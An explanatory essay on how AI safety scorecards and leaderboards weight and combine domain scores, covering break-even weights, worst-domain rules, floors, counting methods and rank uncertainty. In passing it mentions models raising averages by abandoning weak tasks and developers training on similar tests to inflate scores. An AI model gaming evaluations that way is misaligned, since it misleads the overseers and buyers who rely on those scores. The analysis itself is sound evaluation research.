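The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads Anthropic in risk assessment, although both have the same letter grade there. If the institute rounds down, as it seems to, that lead is less than 0.4 points. With the remaining weight split equally among the other domains, risk assessment would then need more than about 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic. Google DeepMind could also be slightly ahead of OpenAI in a domain where they have the same letter.

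For other pairs, we can calculate a break-even weight. Suppose one company leads by g points in a domain and trails by an average of h points in the rest, which have equal weights. It moves ahead overall when the domain's weight exceeds

break-even weight = h / (g + h)

Alibaba Cloud leads Meta by 1.0 in current harms (C- against D-) and trails by an average of 0.64 in the other five domains. It therefore passes Meta once current harms has more than 39% of the weight (0.64/1.64).

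Dominance leaves five pairs unsettled on the published letters, and current harms divides the companies in all five:

| Change in order | Weight on current harms needed, from the letters | Range consistent with the unrounded overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud passes Meta | 39% | 38–50% |
| Z.ai passes Meta | 44% | 37–49% |
| DeepSeek passes xAI | 36% | 29% or more |
| Z.ai passes xAI | 11% | 0–6% |
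| Alibaba Cloud passes xAI | 3% | 0–7% |

The last column allows for rounding. For example, a C- could be any average from 1.7 up to 2.0, but the six domain averages must still produce the published overall score. For Z.ai and xAI, the 11% calculated from the letter grades falls outside the possible range, because the letters leave out about a point of credit that Z.ai earned across its three Fs.

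Equal weighting gives current harms 16.7% of the score. That weight could be anywhere from about 7% to 29% without changing the order of any of the five pairs, so someone who thinks current harms should count for a quarter of the score instead of a sixth would still rank each pair the same way.

Leaving out current harms has a larger effect. Calculated from the letter grades, xAI's average is then 0.54, which moves it from seventh to fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud at 0.48 and Z.ai at 0.34. The unrounded averages would be 0.64 to 0.78 for xAI, 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai. These ranges overlap, but xAI would certainly be fifth if its F for current harms stands for an average below about 0.3, which is likely if most reviewers failed it. However, leaving out current harms also leaves out the sexual images that people made with Grok, which reviewers counted in that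 domain.

Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are much closer to each other, with published scores of 0.87 and 0.88. With the invented averages that reproduced those scores, Alibaba Cloud moves ahead if governance has 18.3% of the weight instead of 16.7%, and few people could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

When one model dominates another, the weights therefore don't affect which ranks higher. For any other pair, the break-even weight shows how easily the order could change. The order is secure if the break-even weight is far outside the range that reasonable people would choose, but if it is close to the published weight, the designer's choice of weight has effectively decided which model looks safer.

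The same test works on models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored language models in nine domains, including privacy, resistance to jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals. With equal weights, GPT-5 mini came first with 81.8 and GPT-4o seventh with 78.0. But GPT-4o scored 91.1 on privacy, while GPT-5 mini scored 69.4. If the other eight domains share the remaining weight equally, GPT-4o comes first once privacy gets more than about 24.5% of the total weight, up from 11.1% under equal weights. Someone choosing a model to handle medical records could easily want privacy to count that much.

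Designers can themselves report how much a ranking depends on its weights. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that run online shops, reports that its top four models and its last one keep their places under three sets of weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) reports that its top four models are the same under every rule it tried, but the order of the first three is an "artefact of the weights".

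### Where can the weights come from?

A common way to set weights is to ask experts to divide 100 tokens among the domains. This is quick, and experts may know things about the risks that others don't. But Paruolo and colleagues point out that experts give more tokens to the domains they consider more important, while the formula uses the tokens as exchange rates between points in different domains. To set those rates, the experts would need to know the range of scores in each domain and what a one-point change means there.

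In the AI Safety Index, experts choose the weights only within each domain. Two reviewers who agree about the facts could still give a company different grades because one gives more weight to military contracts and the other to benchmarks. Readers who see only the average grade can't tell whether reviewers disagreed about the weights or the evidence.

Surveys could give affected people a say. Respondents could choose the safer of each pair of imaginary AI systems, and researchers could work out exchange rates from the answers. This is close to the method Munda and Nardo recommend. But people may find it hard to compare a small chance of a catastrophe with frequent minor harms.

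Dibben and colleagues tried using public spending to set weights for the deprivation index, but spending partly reflects what problems cost to fix. Company budgets would be an even worse basis for weighting AI safety evaluations, because the companies being rated could change the weights by changing their spending.

Principal component analysis is a statistical method that chooses the weights that make the composite vary as much as possible between items. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights don't reflect anyone's view of what matters and are hard to explain. They mention an index of market regulation whose designers replaced this method with a simpler one. Principal component analysis of standardised scores from the AI Safety Index would probably give current harms the lowest weight, because that domain correlates least with the others. A domain that records actual harm shouldn't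 lose influence merely because its scores correlate weakly with the rest.

**The most favourable weights.** A designer can also give every item the weights that make it look best, an approach the OECD handbook calls "benefit of the doubt". Anthropic has the best letter, or shares it, in every domain of the index, so we can compare each company with Anthropic in whichever domain suits that company most:

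| Company | Most favourable domain | Points as a share of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk assessment or existential safety | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment | 100% |
| Meta | Safety frameworks | 63% |
| Alibaba Cloud | Current harms | 63% |
| Z.ai | Current harms | 63% |
| xAI | Safety frameworks | 37% |
| DeepSeek | Current harms | 26% |
| Mistral | Information sharing | 21% |

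The percentages depend on the grade points, but the method is a fair way to answer companies that blame the weights for a low rank. Mistral, for example, can't match Anthropic under any weights. However, the method would be misleading as a safety score, because it would put Google DeepMind level with Anthropic by ignoring five of the six domains, and Meta could keep its score even if its governance got much worse. Designers can require a minimum weight for every domain, but then they have to choose the minimum.

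The weights for failure rates would best come from an estimate of expected harm, with experts or surveys helping to value the damage each kind of failure does.

### Whose priorities should count?

People who use AI for different purposes may reasonably want different weights. Deniz and colleagues wrote six sets of weights, including one for healthcare, one for programming and one for research. They used each set to rank the 15 models that scored highest with equal weights. They based the six sets on regulatory and operational guidelines but describe them as only one reasonable version.

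Four models came first, depending on the weights: GPT-5 mini under three sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 for healthcare, Gemini 3 Flash for customer service and GPT-4o for research. GPT-4o came 14th for programming. On average, switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of pairs of models. Many users would therefore choose a different model if they had a ranking weighted for their own purpose.

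*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ranking can favour one group's priorities without anyone intending it. The study used 135,634 votes from LMArena (now Arena), a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI, so those subjects strongly influenced the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

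In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) ask whether one ranking can serve groups with different preferences. LMArena uses votes to fit a single quality score to each model. If 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse, the fitted ranking follows the majority. A user who tries only the top three then gets a, b and c, which 40% of users rank as the three worst.

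The votes alone don't reveal this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with the same result in every pairwise vote, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three serve everybody well. Distinguishing the two populations requires a record of which votes come from the same person.

Their solution uses a condition called local stability, from the theory of electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable if no model outside it is preferred to everything on the list by more than 1/k of users. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. That is more than one third, so the list of those three is not locally stable. Moving f into the top three would fix this.

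The researchers tested the idea in simulations based on LMArena data, with 20 models and a group of users for each of 20 kinds of prompt. LMArena's method produced an unstable top four and top five when users within a group mostly agreed, but not when their preferences were very mixed. The two new methods were stable for lists of every length in every simulation. The evidence is limited because the groups were artificial and the new methods require control over which models each user compares. Their mathematical guarantees are also much weaker than the simulated results.

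Local stability protects only large groups. In *aiXamine*, GPT-4o ranks first with the research weights but seventh with equal weights. If each of the paper's six sets of weights represents one sixth of users, the equal-weight ranking is still locally stable at every length, because one sixth exceeds the permitted share only when the list has at least seven models, and by then GPT-4o is on it. A research user who tried only the top three would miss the best model for their purpose.

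One reason not to treat safety as a matter of users' preferences is that the people a model might harm may never use it, and they have no vote on LMArena. If 40% of users prefer a model that answers dangerous questions, local stability could require placing it near the top. A hospital can reasonably choose the weights for risks to its own staff, provided it also considers its patients. For risks to the public, such as help with biological weapons, a regulator or another body accountable to the public has a better claim to set the weights than buyers do.

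### Should readers set their own weights?

An adjustable scorecard lets readers see how their priorities change the results, and it keeps them from mistaking the designer's weights for facts about the models. Jung and colleagues built one for LMArena data. Users choose and weight kinds of prompt, and they can read examples to check what a category contains. An earlier system, Dynaboard, let users adjust the weights of measures such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency.

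Jung and colleagues tried their tool with ten people who had developed or evaluated AI. They report that it made the rankings more transparent and helped people evaluate models for their own purposes. Ten interviews can show that a tool is usable, but not that it leads to safer choices. Users of an adjustable safety scorecard would also face the problem that Munda and Nardo describe. They might set a "privacy" slider according to how important they think privacy is, when the setting determines how many privacy failures they would accept in exchange for fewer jailbreaks.

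Adjustable weights also make cherry-picking easier. Using the same letter grades from the AI Safety Index, Alibaba Cloud could advertise fourth place by giving current harms 40% of the weight, and xAI could advertise fifth by giving them none. Both could truthfully say they had used the institute's grades. However, neither could reach the top three under any weights.

A developer that can submit new models has more room to do this. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a leaderboard with a hidden set of test questions. In each round, someone who has seen all the earlier results submits a model and requests a set of weights. With enough attempts, they could find a model and a set of weights that do well on those questions by chance. The paper counts the leaderboard as valid if its score for the best model so far stays close to the true value for the requested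 weights, and examines how many hidden questions this takes.

A developer could still publish only its most flattering weights, even if more questions made the scores accurate. The score's publisher can make this easier to spot by fixing default weights before it sees any results and showing the default ranking beside every custom one. It can also list the break-even weights, which show how far the weights must move from the default before a different model wins. Buyers can guard against their own biases by choosing their weights before they see which model comes first.

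## Should strength in one domain make up for weakness in another?

In a weighted average, enough strength in one domain can usually offset weakness in another, and the weights determine how much is enough. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose one system scores 0 in a critical domain and 1 in every other, while a second system scores b in every domain. If the critical domain has weight w, the first system averages 1 − w, so it ranks higher whenever b is less than 1 − w. With six equally weighted domains, a model that fails every privacy test and passes all the others therefore ranks above a model that passes 83% of the tests in each domain.

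Converting the domains to a common unit doesn't settle whether strength in one should make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats this as a separate question of compensability, meaning whether gains on one component may offset failures on another for the purpose at hand. For a law firm choosing a research tool, a high mathematics score doesn't make up for citations that don't lead to a source.

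### Five ways to combine the same results

Suppose evaluators run 100 tests in each of three domains on two invented models, and record how many each model passes:

| Model | Robustness | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 96% | 90% | 45% |
| Pine | 72% | 70% | 68% |

Here are five rules, roughly from the most compensating to the least:

| Rule | Oak | Pine | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 77.0% | 70.0% | Oak |
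| Geometric mean | 73.0% | 70.0% | Oak |
| Mean squared failure rate (lower is better) | 0.105 | 0.090 | Pine |
| Worst domain | 45% | 68% | Pine |
| At least 50% in every domain | Fails | Passes | Pine |

The rules differ in how much Oak's robustness must rise to make up for a small fall in privacy. Under the arithmetic mean, an equal rise is enough. Under the geometric mean, the rise must be 2.1 times as large as the fall (96/45), and under the squared failure rate about 14 times as large (55/4). Under the worst-domain rule, no rise is enough. A minimum standard also rules out compensation below the cutoff, but a fall in privacy that stays above the cutoff doesn't affect the result.

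Squaring is a convex penalty, meaning that each extra failure adds more to the penalty than the one before. The exponent controls how much more. An exponent of 1 gives the same ranking as the arithmetic mean, and very large exponents approach the worst-domain rule. Oak and Pine swap places at an exponent of about 1.7. England's deprivation index limits cancellation in a similar way, by stretching the deprived end of its scale.

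The geometric mean can be less forgiving of a weak domain than squaring the failure rates. If a model passes 5% of the tests in one domain and 50% in another, a percentage point in the weak domain counts as much as ten in the other under the geometric mean, but only 1.9 under squared failure rates.

### When should failures simply add up?

Oak fails 69 of its 300 tests and Pine fails 90. If the tests represent real use and each failure does the same amount of harm, independently of the others, then Oak causes less harm and a rule that ranks Pine first is wrong. Limiting compensation between domains therefore needs a justification.

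One reason not to let strength in one domain make up for weakness in another is that attackers can choose where to attack. Suppose the three columns were three ways of getting the same dangerous instructions out of a model. An attacker with one attempt would use the route most likely to work, and would succeed 55% of the time against Oak but only 32% of the time against Pine. In that case, the models should be compared by their worst results. This argument doesn't apply to separate harms, such as leaked records and false medical claims, which different people suffer for different reasons.

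Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. If a few leaks are a nuisance but thousands let criminals assemble complete profiles of people, a convex penalty describes the damage better than a plain average.

The people a failure hurts may gain nothing from the model's strengths. If a model leaks patients' records, its honest answers to other users don't help those patients. A regulator might therefore refuse to let honesty offset leaks, even if accepting that trade would reduce total harm, just as a hospital's excellent maternity ward doesn't excuse unsafe surgery.

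### Judging by the worst domain

A worst-domain rule is easy to apply to the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index because it doesn't need grade points, only letters that mean the same in every domain. Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind follows at D, and the other six companies tie at F. Existential safety is every company's lowest or joint-lowest grade, so that domain alone decides the order. Meta ties with Mistral, even though Meta got at least a D- in each of the other five domains and Mistral got an F in four of them. They would still tie if Meta raised its other five grades to an A.

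When companies tie, comparing their next-worst grades fixes most of this. Anthropic then leads OpenAI, because its second-lowest grade is a C+ and OpenAI's is a C. Repeating this separates the other companies too, in the same order as when we compared their sorted letters.

The rule also depends on the tests being equally hard, since a domain with unusually hard tests will tend to be everyone's worst. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, score models on four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Their overall score for a company averages the four:

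| Company | Average of the four | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 59.6 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 48.1 |
| Google | 50.9 | 37.4 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 39.1 |

If we rank by the lowest score instead, Z.ai passes xAI and Alibaba passes Google. All four companies score lowest on harmful manipulation, so their ranking would depend on the domain with the least reliable tests. The researchers rewrote existing benchmark questions, and a human rater judged that only 67% of the rewritten manipulation questions in a sample still tested the same harm, compared with 79% to 96% in the other domains.

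**Noise.** Measurement error tends to make the lowest score too low. Suppose a model's true score is 70 in all six domains, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average will be about 70, give or take 1.2. The lowest score will be about 66, give or take 1.9, and adding more domains would lower it further.

Reynolds describes a partial remedy for this exaggeration. Evaluators can split the trials in two, using one half to find the worst domain and the other half to measure it. That removes the downward bias for the chosen domain, although chance can still lead them to choose the wrong one.

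The same effect complicates the worst-case view that Emmerson and colleagues offer, which applies to questions instead of domains. The model answers several versions of each question, including a version set in a simulated workplace, and only its lowest score counts. This lowered the overall scores of 18 models by 14.8 to 36.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50.

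Some of that fall would happen even if the wording made no difference. A model that answers safely 80% of the time, at random, will answer all five versions of a question safely only 33% of the time. But this randomness still matters, because a user who wants a harmful answer can keep rephrasing the request. Such a user would probably succeed on more questions with Llama than with Gemma, and the averages don't show this.

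The minimum isn't necessarily the best cautious rule either. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three aspects, then compares ways of combining the grades to predict how well an audit detects the kind of fault it is worst at finding. The minimum scored 0.69, the mean 0.68 and the product 0.71. The mean overstated how much assurance an audit gave. The minimum avoided this, and the product avoided it more strongly.

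Using the minimum also hid real improvements. An audit with one grade of 3 and two grades of 1 scores 1, whichever aspect got the 3. But a 3 for evidence raised worst-case assurance by 17.4 points, while a 3 for either of the other aspects didn't raise it.

### Counting failures

Researchers on poverty have developed a rule between an average and a strict set of minimum standards. Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, use two kinds of cutoff:

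1. Set a cutoff in each domain, such as a minimum number of years at school. A person below it is deprived in that domain.
2. Give each domain a weight, and add up the weights of the domains in which the person is deprived.
3. Set a second cutoff for that total. A person who reaches it counts as poor.

If one deprivation is enough to reach the second cutoff, the method works like a set of minimum standards, and anyone who misses one counts as poor. If the cutoff requires deprivation in every domain, only people who are deprived in all of them count as poor. The method needs data on the same person in every domain. England's deprivation index doesn't have this, but AI scorecards already have several results for each company or model.

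The simplest summary is the headcount H, the share of people who are poor. As the Multidimensional Poverty Peer Network (MPPN) points out, H doesn't rise when people who are already poor become more deprived. Alkire and Foster therefore multiply it by A, the average share of deprivations that poor people suffer:

adjusted headcount = H × A

In MPPN's example, one poor person has four of six possible deprivations and another has all six, so the average share of deprivations among the poor (A) is 5/6. If the first person acquires a fifth deprivation, A rises to 11/12. The share of people who are poor (H) stays the same, but the adjusted headcount (H × A) rises.

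We can apply the method to the AI Safety Index by counting the domains in which each company falls below a chosen grade:

| Company | Domains below D- | Domains below D+ | Domains below C- |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| xAI | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 6 | 6 |
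| Mistral | 5 | 6 | 6 |

If failing overall means scoring below C- in at least three domains, six of the nine companies fail. Of those six companies' 36 domain grades, 33 are below C-, so the adjusted headcount is 6/9 × 33/36 = 0.61. With D- as the cutoff, four companies fail and the adjusted headcount is 0.28.

This works with ordinal data because the method uses only which side of the cutoff each result is on. Renumbering the letter grades moves the cutoff along with them, so no company changes sides. However, the count ignores how far below the cutoff a company is. With C- as the cutoff, Meta's D+ for governance counts the same as Mistral's F. Alkire and Foster's family of measures includes others that use the size of the shortfall, but Alkire, Foster, Seth and their co-authors explain that those need cardinal data.

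The cutoffs are also value judgements. Lasso de la Vega writes that the second cutoff "adds arbitrariness to poverty comparisons", and develops ways to check whether a ranking holds under other choices. *Conditions for the most robust multidimensional poverty comparisons using counting measures* (Yalonetzky, 2012) derives conditions under which a comparison holds whatever values the designer chooses.

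The index's letter grades do well on a limited version of this check. If the domains have equal weights and share the same cutoff grade, changing that grade can create ties but can't reverse the order in the table. The cutoff does affect which companies fail. Meta, for example, falls short in one domain if the cutoff is D- and in five if it is C-.

### How carmakers stopped multiplying ratings

Engineers have used a partly compensating rule for decades, and their experience is a warning for AI evaluators. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number for each failure, then starts with the failure that has the highest number.

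Ranking by this product is the same as ranking by the geometric mean, but the ratings don't meet the conditions for using it because they are ordinal. For example, a fault rated 8, 3 and 3 gets 72, and one rated 4, 4 and 5 gets 80. If the manual had numbered the first fault's severity level 9 instead of 8, that fault would get 81 and rank first.

*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) shows that multiplying three ratings often gives very different faults the same score, because the 1,000 possible combinations produce only 120 different scores. A hazardous fault that occurs without warning, affects one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of being detected before production gets 10 × 9 × 4 = 360. A flaw in fit and finish that is just as common but impossible to detect in advance also gets 360 (4 × 9 × 10).

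Wheeler suggests sorting faults by severity first, and using occurrence and then detection only to break ties. This respects the ordinal ratings but allows no compensation. A reader of the article objected that a fault rated 8, 1 and 1 would then outrank one rated 7, 9 and 9, although the second is only slightly less severe and is far more common and much harder to detect.

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook, which AIAG (2019) announced as the first international guide to the method. The handbook replaced the risk priority number with a table that assigns every combination of ratings a High, Medium or Low priority for action. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, explains that the old number weighted the three factors equally and couldn't distinguish between different combinations with the same product. The table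 gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

The change reverses some priorities. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022) point out in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* that ratings of 9, 6 and 1 multiply to 54 but get a High priority, while ratings of 3, 7 and 10 multiply to 210 but get a Low one. High severity alone still doesn't guarantee a High priority, because even the most severe faults get a Low one if they are extremely unlikely.

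A table lets designers judge each combination directly instead of relying on arithmetic with arbitrary numbers. This is practical for three ratings, especially since the handbook groups each into four or five levels. The AI Safety Index has six domains and 13 possible letter grades, which give about 4.8 million combinations. Using three broad bands per domain would reduce that to 729, which a panel could cover with a few general rules.

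### Floors and vetoes in AI evaluation

Several recent schemes for evaluating AI limit how far strengths can offset weaknesses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) averages an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves safety out of the overall score and treats it as a hard constraint. Under its safety formula, an agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks, and no harm in the rest, scores 0.99. If the agent's other three scores were all 0.80, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to 0.85.

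Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose numerical vetoes. They rate systems from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions. A system that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets 0 for safety, and one that asks for confirmation in fewer than 80% of the cases that require it can't get more than 1 for oversight. The veto works only if users follow the researchers' advice to report the eight ratings separately. If someone averaged the ratings, a system with 0 for safety and 4 for everything else would still get 3.5. The researchers have yet to test the framework across real deployments.

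AI developers' own safety policies also treat severe risks one at a time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include capability thresholds, the points at which a capability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI says it won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

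According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework has three main categories (biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement), and each triggers its own safeguards. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology therefore still needs the safeguards for biology, even if its cyber capabilities are weak. These thresholds are conditional floors, since the protection a model must have depends on what it can do.

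A floor prevents compensation only if the developer enforces it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that an internal safety group makes recommendations, but company leaders make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' thresholds are rarely quantitative, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed one. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a red line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

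A precise number doesn't guarantee a useful floor either. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI promised quantitative thresholds. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes one of them, a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass. The post also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so even a much stricter limit might not prevent the most serious harms.

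Noise is also a problem for floors, especially when a model must clear several. If a model's true score is one standard error above the floor in each of six domains, and the errors are independent, it will pass any one test 84% of the time but all six only 35% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running more tests near the floor, or by setting floors only in domains where they want a veto.

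Reynolds notes that where to set a red line and what error rate to tolerate are choices about values, which can't be settled by evidence about a test. The same is true of weights. But a floor is easier to debate, because people can discuss whether a model that leaks data in half of all tests is acceptable without first working out how many points of honesty a point of privacy is worth.

### What each rule rewards

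The combining rule also affects which problems a developer has reason to fix. Suppose that for the same money, Oak's developer could raise its honesty by 6 points, from 90% to 96%, or its privacy by 2 points, from 45% to 47%:

| Rule | Gain from improving honesty | Gain from improving privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Geometric mean | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
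| Fall in mean squared failure rate | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Worst domain | None | 2 points |
| At least 50% in every domain | None | None |

In the first row, the developer gets more credit for the cheaper improvement and may never fix privacy. Critics of averages can object to this, but it is what we should want if the weights match the harm that failures do, because spending the money on honesty prevents more harm. The incentive is bad when the weights are wrong, or when the developer raises the honesty score by training on similar tests without making the model more honest in real use.

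The worst-domain rule has the opposite fault, because it would reward spending the whole budget on privacy even if each privacy failure were trivial and each dishonest answer were serious. Under a minimum standard, the developer gets credit for improving privacy only when the score reaches 50%, and has no reason to improve it further.

Combining a floor with an average avoids some of these problems. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends deciding which systems are acceptable before using a score to rank them. With a floor of 50% for each domain, Oak is excluded, leaving only Pine. If Oak's developer raises its privacy to 50%, Oak qualifies and ranks first, with an average of 78.7% against Pine's 70%, even though Pine still protects privacy much better. An evaluator who wouldn't accept that result needs a higher floor for privacy, or a rule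 that keeps penalising weak privacy above the floor.

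## How certain is a place in the ranking?

A published rank depends on measurements that could have come out differently and on choices another evaluator could reasonably have made differently. A rank range shows how much the rank could change as a result. It is the set of places an item takes when an analyst varies the uncertain measurements and choices within plausible limits.

### Measurement error, missing evidence and method

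Ash led Birch by 0.78 to 0.75 in the invented table, where 20% of attacks on Birch succeeded. If the evaluator made 100 attacks, that 20% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 4 percentage points. Birch would come first if its true rate were below 16.7%, which is less than one standard error below the measured rate. Running more attacks would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't correct for a judge who consistently favours one model.

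Missing evidence is harder to express as a margin of error. Averaging Qwen3.6 Max's five available results on the Risk Index is equivalent to assuming it would have scored 56.3, their average, on the missing test. If the missing result could be anything from 0 to 100, Qwen's score could be anywhere from 46.9 to 63.6, and its rank from third to seventh out of eight.

How to treat a missing result depends on why it is missing. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take part in ten online psychology experiments and checked whether their answers showed the same patterns as people's. When a session produced too little data to test for a pattern, the researchers left that pattern out, because a missing measurement doesn't show that the pattern is absent. But they counted a task that returned no scores as zero, since a model could otherwise raise its average by abandoning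 the tasks it does badly on. A safety evaluator could use the same distinction, so that a company doesn't gain by withholding a bad result and a model doesn't lose marks because the scoring program failed to read its answers.

Doubts about method differ from both of these because there is no true value to find. For example, testing cannot show whether an A for honesty is worth four points or eight.

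### Recalculating the ranking many times

An uncertainty analysis combines these doubts. The statisticians Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola set out the approach in a 2005 article, and the OECD handbook recommends it. It works like this:

1. List every uncertain input and choice, with its plausible alternatives. For a safety score, these include the margin of error of each failure rate, possible values for missing results, the normalisation method, a range for each weight and several combining rules.
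2. Pick one alternative for each at random.
3. Recalculate all the composite scores and rank the models.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. For each model, report the median rank and the range that contains, say, 90% of its ranks.

A sensitivity analysis then finds which choices move the ranks most, for example by changing one and holding the others fixed.

If we leave out measurement error, a small version for Ash, Birch and Cedar has only 16 combinations, so we can check them all. The evaluator can use the usual grade points or make each grade worth twice the one below. They can weight the domains equally or give one of them half the weight. And they can average the normalised scores, or penalise weak domains by averaging the squares of the distances from a perfect 1. The table shows who comes first:

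| Grade points | Combining rule | Equal weights | Half on capability | Half on robustness | Half on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Mean | Ash | Ash | Ash | Birch |
| Doubling | Mean | Birch | Ash | Ash | Birch |
| Usual | Squared distances | Birch | Ash | Birch | Birch |
| Doubling | Squared distances | Birch | Birch | Birch | Birch |

Cedar is last in every combination, while Ash and Birch are each first in some and second in others. Ash comes first in only 6 of the 16 combinations. If the evaluator had varied only the weights, Ash would have come first in three cases out of four, and its lead would have looked fairly safe.

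The capability column shows why the analyst should vary everything together. Ash keeps first place there if we change only the grade points or only the combining rule, but loses it if we change both.

These counts depend on which alternatives we put on the list, so Ash's 6 out of 16 is not the probability that it is the safer model.

### An official audit

The Global Innovation Index ranks economies on how innovative they are, and the latest edition is WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026). WIPO is the UN agency for intellectual property. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits the index at the request of its developers. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, recalculated the ranking of 139 economies 5,000 times. Saisana was one of the auditors. They varied three things:

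- **Weights.** Each of the five "input" domains could have 10% to 30% of the weight in its half of the index, and each of the two "output" domains 40% to 60% in the other half.
- **Missing data.** The auditors either left gaps, as the index does, or filled them with one of two statistical estimates. One of these used the values of the ten most similar economies.
- **Combining rule.** They used the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and rules in between.

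For 85 of the 139 economies, the range containing 90% of the ranks was less than ten places wide. For seven it was more than 20 places wide, and the auditors advise readers not to take those ranks at face value. Brunei had the widest range, 33 places around its published rank of 88th.

Missing data used to make places in the ranking much less certain. Up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. The developers then began to require data for at least 66% of the indicators in each half of the index, and the auditors credit this rule with narrowing the ranges.

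Even this audit covers only some of the uncertainty, because the auditors treated the cleaned data as free of error and didn't vary the normalisation method. The index's two halves also have a correlation of 0.90, so changing the weights can't move most economies far. Scores in different AI safety domains are often less correlated, so the rank ranges in a combined safety ranking could be wider.

### Tests that vary only the weights

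AI evaluators who test their rankings often change only the weights. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) tested four models in conversations with simulated children from four age groups, then scored the models' answers on nine aspects of safety. GPT-5 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They then ran 10,000 trials in which they changed the weights at random by up to 10%, and the order stayed the same in 94% of the trials.

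That result is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 is really safer than Claude. GPT-5 scored at least as well as Claude on eight of the nine aspects and trailed only on privacy, by 0.04. With the other aspects weighted equally, privacy would need about 32% of the weight to put Claude ahead, so small changes to the weights could hardly reverse their order. In the 6% of trials where the order changed, Gemini and DeepSeek probably swapped places, because each led the other by a wide margin on some aspects. For example, DeepSeek led by 0.26 on appropriate content and Gemini by 0.23 on privacy.

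Measurement error casts more doubt on first place. GPT-5 scored 0.777 ± 0.016 and Claude 0.762 ± 0.018, so their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If the errors are independent, there is roughly an 11% chance that Claude's true score is higher. Murali and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.01), which is hard to reconcile with those intervals unless they compared the models' answers to the same conversations.

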